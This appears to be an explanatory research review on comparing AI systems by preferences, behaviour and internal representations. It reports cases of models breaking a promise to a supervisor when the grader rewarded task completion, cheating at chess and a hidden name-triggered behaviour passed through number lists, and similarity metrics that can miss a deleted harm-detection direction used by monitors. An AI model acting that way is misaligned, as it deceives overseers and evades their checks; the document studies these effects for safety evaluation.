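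Some differences in preferences also don't show up in separate pairwise questions, no matter how many are asked. For example, one system might follow the ranking A-B-C 60% of the time and the reverse 40% of the time, while another chooses at random 80% of the time and otherwise follows A-B-C. Both pick A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time, but only the first system ever clearly prefers C. Asking each system to rank all three outcomes in a single answer could reveal the difference.

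### Do fitted utilities predict behaviour?

Even a good model of a system's choices may not predict what the system does in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven language models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved. The utilities predicted which of two outcomes a model would choose in new comparisons, with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

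This is consistent with Chawla and colleagues' findings. Predicting the chosen option requires only the right order, while their test uses the exact percentages, so a single ranking can do well on the first and fail the second. The domains also differ, and a choice between saving many lives and saving few is probably easier to predict than a choice between two jokes.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome was one of the model's favourites in one version of the prompt and one of its least favourites in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without being told the outcome at stake.

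| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | Model and task combinations with a clear effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" role against "skilled" role | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The judges could evidently detect better work, and the models could produce it when told to, so a lack of ability in either doesn't explain why utility showed no effect. There was still no effect when the differences in utility were larger or when the models could reason before writing essays.

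Preferences may still affect some behaviour. When success would fund something generally harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no outcome attached, even after the researchers removed refusals. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals. Fitted utilities may therefore help predict decisions that resemble the original questions, such as which charity to recommend, but not effort. The study tested seven models and left out the latest frontier models because of cost.

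The correlation between two systems' utilities could therefore overstate or understate how similar they are in how hard they work for different users or causes. A tester can compare this directly by running Zhou and Ackerman's paired prompts on both systems and measuring how much the quality of each system's work changes between the prompts in a pair.

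## Comparing systems by what they do

Zhou and Ackerman's writing test compared how models act with the preferences they state. Behavioural measures also look at what models do, but they compare two systems' outputs on the same inputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that many of these measures need no access to a model's internals. Behavioural measures also rarely need to cancel transformations first, because outputs have fixed meanings. But two systems can do the same thing for different reasons, and these measures ignore that difference.

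### Distances between outputs

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two systems' top answers differ. For a set of inputs $D$, where $\hat y_1(x)$ and $\hat y_2(x)$ are the top answers to input $x$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_1(x)\neq\hat y_2(x)\right].$$

The disagreement rate ignores confidence. Total variation and KL divergence compare the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the two systems give to every answer:

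$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_y|p(y)-q(y)|,\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities the two systems give to the same set of answers. KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities and usually changes when $p$ and $q$ swap places. The examples in the first two rows below come from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025).

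| System 1 | System 2 | Top answer | Total variation | KL, system 1 first | KL, system 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.49 | different | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.49 | same | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.999999, 0.000001 | same | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Suppose the second answer in the last row is harmful. System 1 gives it once in a hundred tries and system 2 once in a million. The total variation between them is about the same as if the rates were 50% and 51%. KL divergence is about eight times as large with system 1 first as with system 2 first, so a tester looking for rare bad answers should put the suspect system first.

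For longer texts, researchers usually compare the two models' probabilities for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, average the KL divergence over all $N$ tokens in a batch of texts:

$$\frac1N\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_n D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\right).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a continuation written by model $S$, and $y_{<n}$ is the part of $y$ before token $n$. The average therefore covers only text that $S$ tends to write.

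### Different observations, same behaviour

These distances require both systems to receive the same inputs. Two robots with different cameras never do, even if they behave identically. Bisimulation metrics handle this by comparing situations according to what happens next. The distance between states $s$ and $t$ is

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\left(|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d(\tau(s,a),\tau(t,a))\right).$$

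$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance achievable by matching the possible next states of $s$ with those of $t$. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, we can compute it by starting with $d=0$ everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle. The distance does not depend on what the states look like, so two states are at distance zero whenever every action brings the same reward in both and leads to next states that can be matched at distance zero.

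Policy-similarity metrics replace the difference in reward with a difference in action. To compare two systems, we can use one system's policy in $s$ and the other's in $t$:

$$d(s,t)=\text{TV}(\pi_1(s),\pi_2(t))+\gamma\,W_d(\tau^{\pi_1}(s),\tau^{\pi_2}(t)),$$

where $\tau^{\pi}(s)$ is the distribution over next states when policy $\pi$ chooses the action.

For example, two robots walk down corridors that differ only in wall color. If both take two steps and then jump over a gap, their distance is 0. If the second robot stops at the gap instead and the run ends there, the distance is $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 with a discount of 0.9. A difference in the fifty-first action would contribute only about 0.005. The metric is therefore a poor choice for long tasks in which the harmful step might come last, unless the discount is very close to 1.

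Ignoring appearance can also hide a difference that matters. If a delivery robot's reward has no term for people, a bisimulation metric may assign zero distance between a corridor blocked by a person and one blocked by a box. The policy version would separate them if the robot acted differently around people.

### Agreement by chance

Two systems can agree often just because both are accurate. If each answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on $0.9\times0.9=81\%$ of questions and both are wrong on $0.1\times0.1=1\%$, so they agree on 82% even though they share no more errors than expected by chance.

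Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for this:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent systems with the same accuracies.

| Accuracy of each system | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Error consistency |
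|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 60% | 90% | 52% | 0.79 |

Questions about values often have no correct answer, but a similar problem arises when one response is much more common than the others. Two assistants that each refuse 5% of requests, independently of each other, agree on 90.5% of them. Out of 400 requests, each refuses about 20, but on average they both refuse only one. Cohen's kappa uses the same formula as error consistency, with the chance term calculated from how often each system gives each response.

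Goel and colleagues point out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores probabilities. Their alternative is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which they define for multiple-choice questions.

The first step is to find the probability that the systems would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}}^p=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

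The second step estimates how much agreement to expect by chance. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the systems give to the correct option. CAPA imagines two independent systems that give these probabilities to the correct option and divide the rest evenly among the wrong ones. With $m$ options per question, they would agree with probability

$$c_{\text{exp}}^p=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

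Substituting these two values for $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$ in the error consistency formula gives the CAPA score.

Suppose two fully confident systems answer ten questions with four options each, and both get the same seven right. Chance agreement is $0.49+0.09/3=0.52$. CAPA is 1 if the systems also choose the same wrong options and $(0.7-0.52)/0.48=0.375$ if they always choose different wrong options, while error consistency is 1 in both cases.

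CAPA measures shared mistakes, so a system can score 0 when compared with an exact copy of itself. For example, if the system gives the correct answer to every yes/no question a probability of 0.9, observed and chance agreement are both 0.82, which gives a score of 0. That score makes sense for someone who wants one copy to catch the other's random errors, because those errors would fall on different questions. But it makes CAPA unsuitable for checking whether two systems are the same.

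### Models that judge and teach similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine language models judged the free-text answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems in 14 subjects. The judges didn't see the correct answers. Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

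Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will probably mark it as correct.

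Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In a second experiment, small models supervised larger ones by labelling their training data on 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Part of the improvement came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. The supervisor correctly answered some test questions that the larger model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the larger model got 42% of those questions right.

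Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the evidence is correlational. To prove that similarity causes these effects, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable. Still, high similarity can be a warning sign when one model has to check another.

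### Why behaviour doesn't reveal goals

A system can act well because it has good goals, or because good behaviour currently serves some other goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can settle such questions without further assumptions.

They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, $p(R)=\pi$. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and errors. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One example is the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

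A chess player who loses every game might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Several explanations fit any policy $\pi$:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Always outputs $\pi$ |
| 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
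| A realistic $R$ | A realistic $p$, with human-like errors |
| $-R$ | Reverses the sign of its reward function, then applies $p$ |

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists normally do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce $\pi$, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The first three explanations need only that program and a few extra lines, which makes them about as simple as possible. The last one needs only two more minus signs than the realistic one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish $R$ from its opposite.

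These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex than the first three. They support this with evidence that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person.

Cao and colleagues' result for two environments relied on knowing how the agent turned rewards into choices. Without that knowledge, more environments don't help, because an agent with reward $-R$ and the reversed planner behaves the same as the original agent in every environment.

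Two such systems are at distance zero under every behavioural measure. But if an upgrade gave both chess players perfect planning, one would start winning and the other would keep losing. A behavioural comparison is therefore safe for predicting what unmodified systems will do in the situations tested, but not what will happen when their abilities improve.

People infer each other's goals all the time, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. In practice, we have to decide which assumptions are reasonable for AI systems. It seems far-fetched that a system would competently pursue the opposite of its goals, but it seems plausible that one would help users only because its grader rewards it for helping.

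### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, show what becomes possible with explicit assumptions. They had language models play games for tokens with a partner and fitted a utility function of the form

$$U=\frac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E\right\}.$$

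$X$ and $Y$ are the earnings of the model and its partner, and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ represent concern for money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. Altruism, $\theta_a$, is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings.

A second set of parameters describes imperfect decisions. If $q(s,a)$ is the value of an action according to the utility function, the model chooses it with a probability proportional to

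$$\exp\left(\beta q(s,a)+b\,\mathbf{1}[a=a_{\text{prev}}]\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the precision of its choices and $b$ its tendency to repeat the previous action, $a_{\text{prev}}$. There are two versions of this rule, $p_{\text{full}}$ for planning to the end of the game and $p_{\text{one}}$ for planning one step ahead. The model chooses completely at random with probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise, it plans one step ahead with probability $\omega$ and to the end of the game with probability $1-\omega$. With $|A|$ available actions, this gives

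$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\epsilon}{|A|}+(1-\epsilon)\,p_{\text{mix}},\qquad p_{\text{mix}}=\omega\,p_{\text{one}}+(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}.$$

A discount factor applies only to full planning. Because $\beta$ can't be negative, the method assumes that models don't systematically prefer lower-value actions, which rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner. The method also begins with a bias towards explanations in which the model plans well.

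A model that contributes little to a shared fund might care little about others or fail to plan ahead. To separate these explanations, Abels and colleagues varied the incentives across 500 scenarios in each of three games. In the first, contributing to a shared fund costs the contributor but raises total earnings. In the second, contributing too little risks a loss for both players. In the third, players share a resource that can run out. The prompt included the fixed rule that the model's partner followed. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

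The researchers also gave the models 15 standalone tests of their preferences, such as choosing how to divide money. With no instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but their estimated altruism in the games was close to zero. Errors in long-term planning can't fully explain this difference, because the models also earned more for themselves in the final round than their test answers predicted.

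In other runs, the models received instructions about what to value. The full method predicted new choices better than either a version that assumed the instructed preferences and fitted only the errors or one that fitted preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. Parameters fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that the model pursued its instructed preferences perfectly.

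Better predictions don't prove that the method has separated preferences from errors correctly, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may not be unique. For example, when they told models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the game about avoiding losses but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the assumed decision process may not have fit that game. Still, the method lets a tester compare either the preference weights alone, ignoring differences in planning, or both the weights and the planning.

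### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

During training, a grader (an automated process that scores a model's outputs) usually rewards what users and developers want. A model that aims for high scores therefore behaves like one that aims to help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two aims by changing what models believed about what the grader rewards and what users and developers want.

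They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as style guides and news articles. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader prefers a coding style $f$, for example double quotation marks, and that users prefer the alternative, $\neg f$. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. If $R$ is now the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

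$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader }f,\text{ users }\neg f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader }\neg f,\text{ users }f),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}r=\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. The same test works with developers instead of users.

The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In early trials they described only one party's, and models assumed that the others would want the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted to see.

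To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader for the version trained to please users, perhaps because the original model already leaned towards pleasing the grader.

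The team then tested checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

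| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

If both checkpoints had believed only that the grader rewards honesty, the later one would have looked more trustworthy, because it broke its promise 9% of the time and the earlier one 24%. But comparing results across beliefs suggests that the later checkpoint's honesty depended much more on the grader. Coding style showed a similar trend. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed little.

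This approach assumes that the documents change the model's beliefs without also changing its goals, and the team didn't broadly test for side effects. A gap of zero might also mean only that the model failed to recall the documents. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The method also ignores whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification while it pursues something else, a difference that could matter greatly.

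### False alarms from noise, wording and length

Two identical systems can disagree because their answers are partly random. If a system chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, two runs of it differ 48% of the time. Subtracting the average rate at which each system disagrees with itself solves this, because

$$P(\text{1 and 2 differ})-\frac12\left[P(\text{1 differs from itself})+P(\text{2 differs from itself})\right]=\frac12\sum_y\left(p(y)-q(y)\right)^2.$$

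The result is zero exactly when both systems have the same probabilities. If the second system's probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, the raw disagreement rate is 52% and the corrected value is 0.04.

Using fewer questions makes the agreement rate noisier. With 100 independent questions, an agreement rate of 82% has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so a second pair of systems with 76% agreement may be at least as similar.

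A measure that compares exact text can report a difference between systems that differ only in wording. It counts "Yes" and "Certainly" as different answers, even if the user would do the same thing after reading either. Goel and colleagues limited their study to multiple-choice questions partly because existing measures for free text are sensitive to syntax and style. One remedy is to group answers by meaning before comparing them, which cannot increase total variation.

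Length affects exact comparisons too. If two runs of the same model have a 98% chance of choosing the same next token when their texts match so far, they produce identical 100-token answers only 13% of the time. KL divergence summed over tokens also tends to grow with length. Averaging it per token corrects for this but can hide a decisive word. If two models differ only in whether they write "will" or "won't" before "delete the files", a divergence of 2 at that token becomes an average of 0.004 over a 500-token answer.

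Whether style matters depends on what the comparison is for. A user who only wants working code can ignore the choice of quotation marks, but Højmark and colleagues used that choice to find out whom a model was trying to please.

### When unrelated data transmit a trait

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the rest. Afterwards, the student often names owls as its favourite animal.

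A measure that groups outputs by meaning would treat these lists as equivalent to an ordinary model's. This is correct for a user who needs random-looking numbers, but it hides a difference that matters to a developer who plans to train on the lists.

A simplified calculation shows why unrelated data can be enough. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small vector $\delta$. On the number prompts, their outputs then differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. One small training step that reduces the squared difference in outputs moves the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the direction towards the teacher is

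$$\delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right)=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge0.$$

Imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. The argument for this requires both models to start from the same parameters.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer can also occur without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. They compared students of biased teachers with students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any comparison student did in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and their original training data came in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*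 (2026) attributes the weaker transfer to signals specific to each model.

Number frequencies alone can carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family of open models. Comparing number frequencies could therefore reveal that a teacher differs from an ordinary model, but not which trait it might transmit.

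Traits more serious than animal preferences also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at a chess task it couldn't win fairly. After training on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists, students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another experiment, a teacher had learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. A test without female names would have missed this behaviour.

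The effect depends heavily on how the student learns. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it occurs only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that restricts how training can change a model, and that it peaks at intermediate levels of restriction. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each level, the tightest restriction instead produced the strongest transfer. The student then named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when training could change every parameter freely. Larger amounts of varied data also strengthened the effect. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia without LoRA.

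Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on context, which is a problem for testers. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the original 9%. The form of the question matters too. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers.

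Filtering the data more strictly may not prevent transfer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment in which a misaligned teacher guided a student's training on the student's own answers. Filtering out 15–20% of the samples left the student just as misaligned after three rounds of training. A more direct check is to train one student on the suspect model's outputs and another on an unmodified version's, then compare the two. In the chess experiment, the students' behaviour differed clearly even though all the training data consisted only of numbers. Students trained on numbers from the unmodified model, or from versions with random changes to their activations, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

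## How representation measures treat rotation, scale and small directions

A model that has learned a hidden trait from lists of numbers may behave normally on every prompt a tester thinks of. Representation measures instead compare the activations inside two networks. They have to ignore more differences than behavioural measures do, because neurons, unlike answers, don't automatically mean the same thing in both networks. Most of these measures ignore rotation and overall scale. The most popular one, CKA, also gives almost no weight to directions in which the activations vary little, so it can miss differences that matter for safety.

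### Why neurons do not match one to one

Neurons in a layer have no natural order. If we swap neurons 5 and 80 together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, we can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. The neuron's activations double, but the network's output stays the same. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes both changes as leaving a network's function intact.

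We can pair each neuron with the one it correlates with best in another network if the networks differ only in the order and scale of their neurons. But two networks can also divide the same information differently. Suppose one network has a neuron for an object's width and a neuron for its height, while the other has neurons for width plus height and width minus height. Each pair can be calculated from the other. Yet if width and height are uncorrelated and vary equally, every neuron correlates equally strongly (0.71 or −0.71) with both neurons in the other network, so none has a best match.

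Real networks seem closer to the second case. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attempt to find groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activations. In intermediate layers, even the largest matching groups were very small.

### The four measures

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' activations for the same $n$ inputs, with inputs as rows and neurons as columns. We first subtract each column's average.

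Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of $X$'s neurons and a weighted sum of $Y$'s neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. If that layer has $p$ neurons and the correlations are $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_p$, a common summary is

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p\rho_i^2.$$

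Since the weights can take any value, multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix doesn't change the CCA score. CCA therefore ignores rotation and scale, but also a change that stretches one direction a thousandfold and leaves the others unchanged.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the inputs instead of the neurons. The table $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which is large when the network represents both inputs strongly and in a similar way. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two networks' tables:

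$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA does not change under orthogonal transformations, which preserve dot products, or under overall scaling, which the denominator removes. Stretching a single direction does affect it.

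Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d^2=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Dividing each representation by its Frobenius norm beforehand removes scale as well and keeps $d^2$ between 0 and 2.

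Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brains with each other and with artificial networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses a version that tabulates the squared distances between each network's activations for different inputs, $D_{ij}=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$, and takes the cosine between the two networks' tables as the score. This score ignores rotation, scale and any constant added to all the activations.

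A high score should be compared with the score that unrelated data would get. Squared distances are never negative, so this version of RSA gives about 0.83 to two independent sets of normally distributed random points in ten dimensions. CKA has a similar problem when neurons outnumber inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the standard formula then approaches 1 even for unrelated data, and recommends a debiased version. For independent random activations of 1,000 neurons on 100 inputs, the standard formula gives about 0.91.

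### The case against ignoring every linear map

There is a good argument for CCA's broad invariance. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix of weights, so if we transform the activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the weights by $A^{-1}$, the changes cancel and the output is the same.

Kornblith and colleagues reject this argument, partly because a measure that ignores all linear maps is useless for wide layers. If two layers each have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and in each layer no input's activations are a linear combination of the others', some linear map turns one layer's representation into the other's. The measure must then give every such pair the same score, even when one network has learned the task and the other has random weights. There are not always enough inputs to avoid this, because some convolutional networks have layers with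 more neurons than their training set has images.

Their other objections concern what the scale of a direction means. Gradient descent learns first from the directions with the most variance, so if training stops early, the result depends on each direction's scale. The largest directions also tend to recur in networks that start from different random weights. Distances between inputs depend mostly on those directions, and image-editing methods rely on these distances. CCA cannot distinguish two networks that share only their largest directions from two that share only their smallest.

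One test compared the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ found it only 10.6% of the time, which is about chance. This result helped make CKA popular, but it doesn't carry over well to Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. All the measures did better than chance on Transformers, and CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

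### Deleting one direction

We can rewrite linear CKA in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions that together account for a representation's variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$ and the unit vector $u_i$ records how the inputs are arranged along it, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

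$R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ is the same double sum without the variances, divided by $p$. So CCA weights all directions equally, while CKA weights a direction that both networks share in proportion to the square of its variance.

If one direction of a representation holds 50% of the variance and fifty others hold 1% each, deleting one of the small directions lowers the sum of squared variances from 0.2550 to 0.2549. CKA between the original and the edited version is then $\sqrt{0.2549/0.2550}\approx0.9998$, and the squared Procrustes distance is $2-2\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.01$. The CCA column below averages over all 51 original directions.

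| Directions deleted | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that holds 1% | 0.9998 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| All fifty that hold 1% | 0.990 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| The one that holds 50% | 0.140 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

The changes in the second and third rows each remove half the variance. Procrustes scores them as equally large, while CKA falls only slightly in the second row and almost to zero in the third. CCA does the reverse. The usual CCA formula, which divides by the width of the narrower layer, would give a perfect 1 in every row because each remaining direction has an exact match in the original.

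A direction with 1% of the variance can hold all of the network's information about something. If a model uses that direction to record whether a request is harmful, deleting it disables anything that reads only that direction, including later layers that decide whether to refuse and any monitor a safety team has trained on it. A CKA of 0.9998 would then fail to reveal an important difference. If the direction holds only noise, the same score is appropriate because the difference doesn't matter.

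CKA reacts weakly to small changes of other kinds too. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that $1-\text{CKA}$ is at most $2\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in the table of dot products. Halving the change therefore cuts the largest possible drop in the score to about a quarter. The paper uses CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another, and tolerance of small changes helps with that task. A model made by merging Llama-2-7B with other models still scored 0.9992 against the original. But that score would be weak evidence that the merger had not added a dangerous trait.

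*POUR* (2025), which proposes a method for making networks unlearn information, likewise treats it as an advantage that local unlearning updates barely change the CKA score. An auditor checking whether hazardous knowledge is gone needs a measure that detects such updates. Thresholds can make this problem worse. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) studies how instructions at the start of a conversation change a model's activations, and counts a layer as affected when its average CKA falls below 0.95. By that standard, a layer would not count as affected even if all fifty small directions in the example were deleted.

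### Scoring a measure by what it detects

In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested whether this weakness appeared in a real network. They used BERT, a small language model by current standards, and deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with the smallest. To see how much useful information remained, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations. The probe judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

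They counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a larger distance than is typical between two BERT models that differ only in random seed. They tested CKA, Procrustes and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
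| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

But PWCCA has a serious fault. It measured a greater distance between layer 7 of one model and layer 7 of a model trained from another seed than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. Anyone using it to compare separately trained systems would constantly get false alarms. CKA distinguished the corresponding layer from layers three steps away, while Procrustes did so only at a gap of four or five layers.

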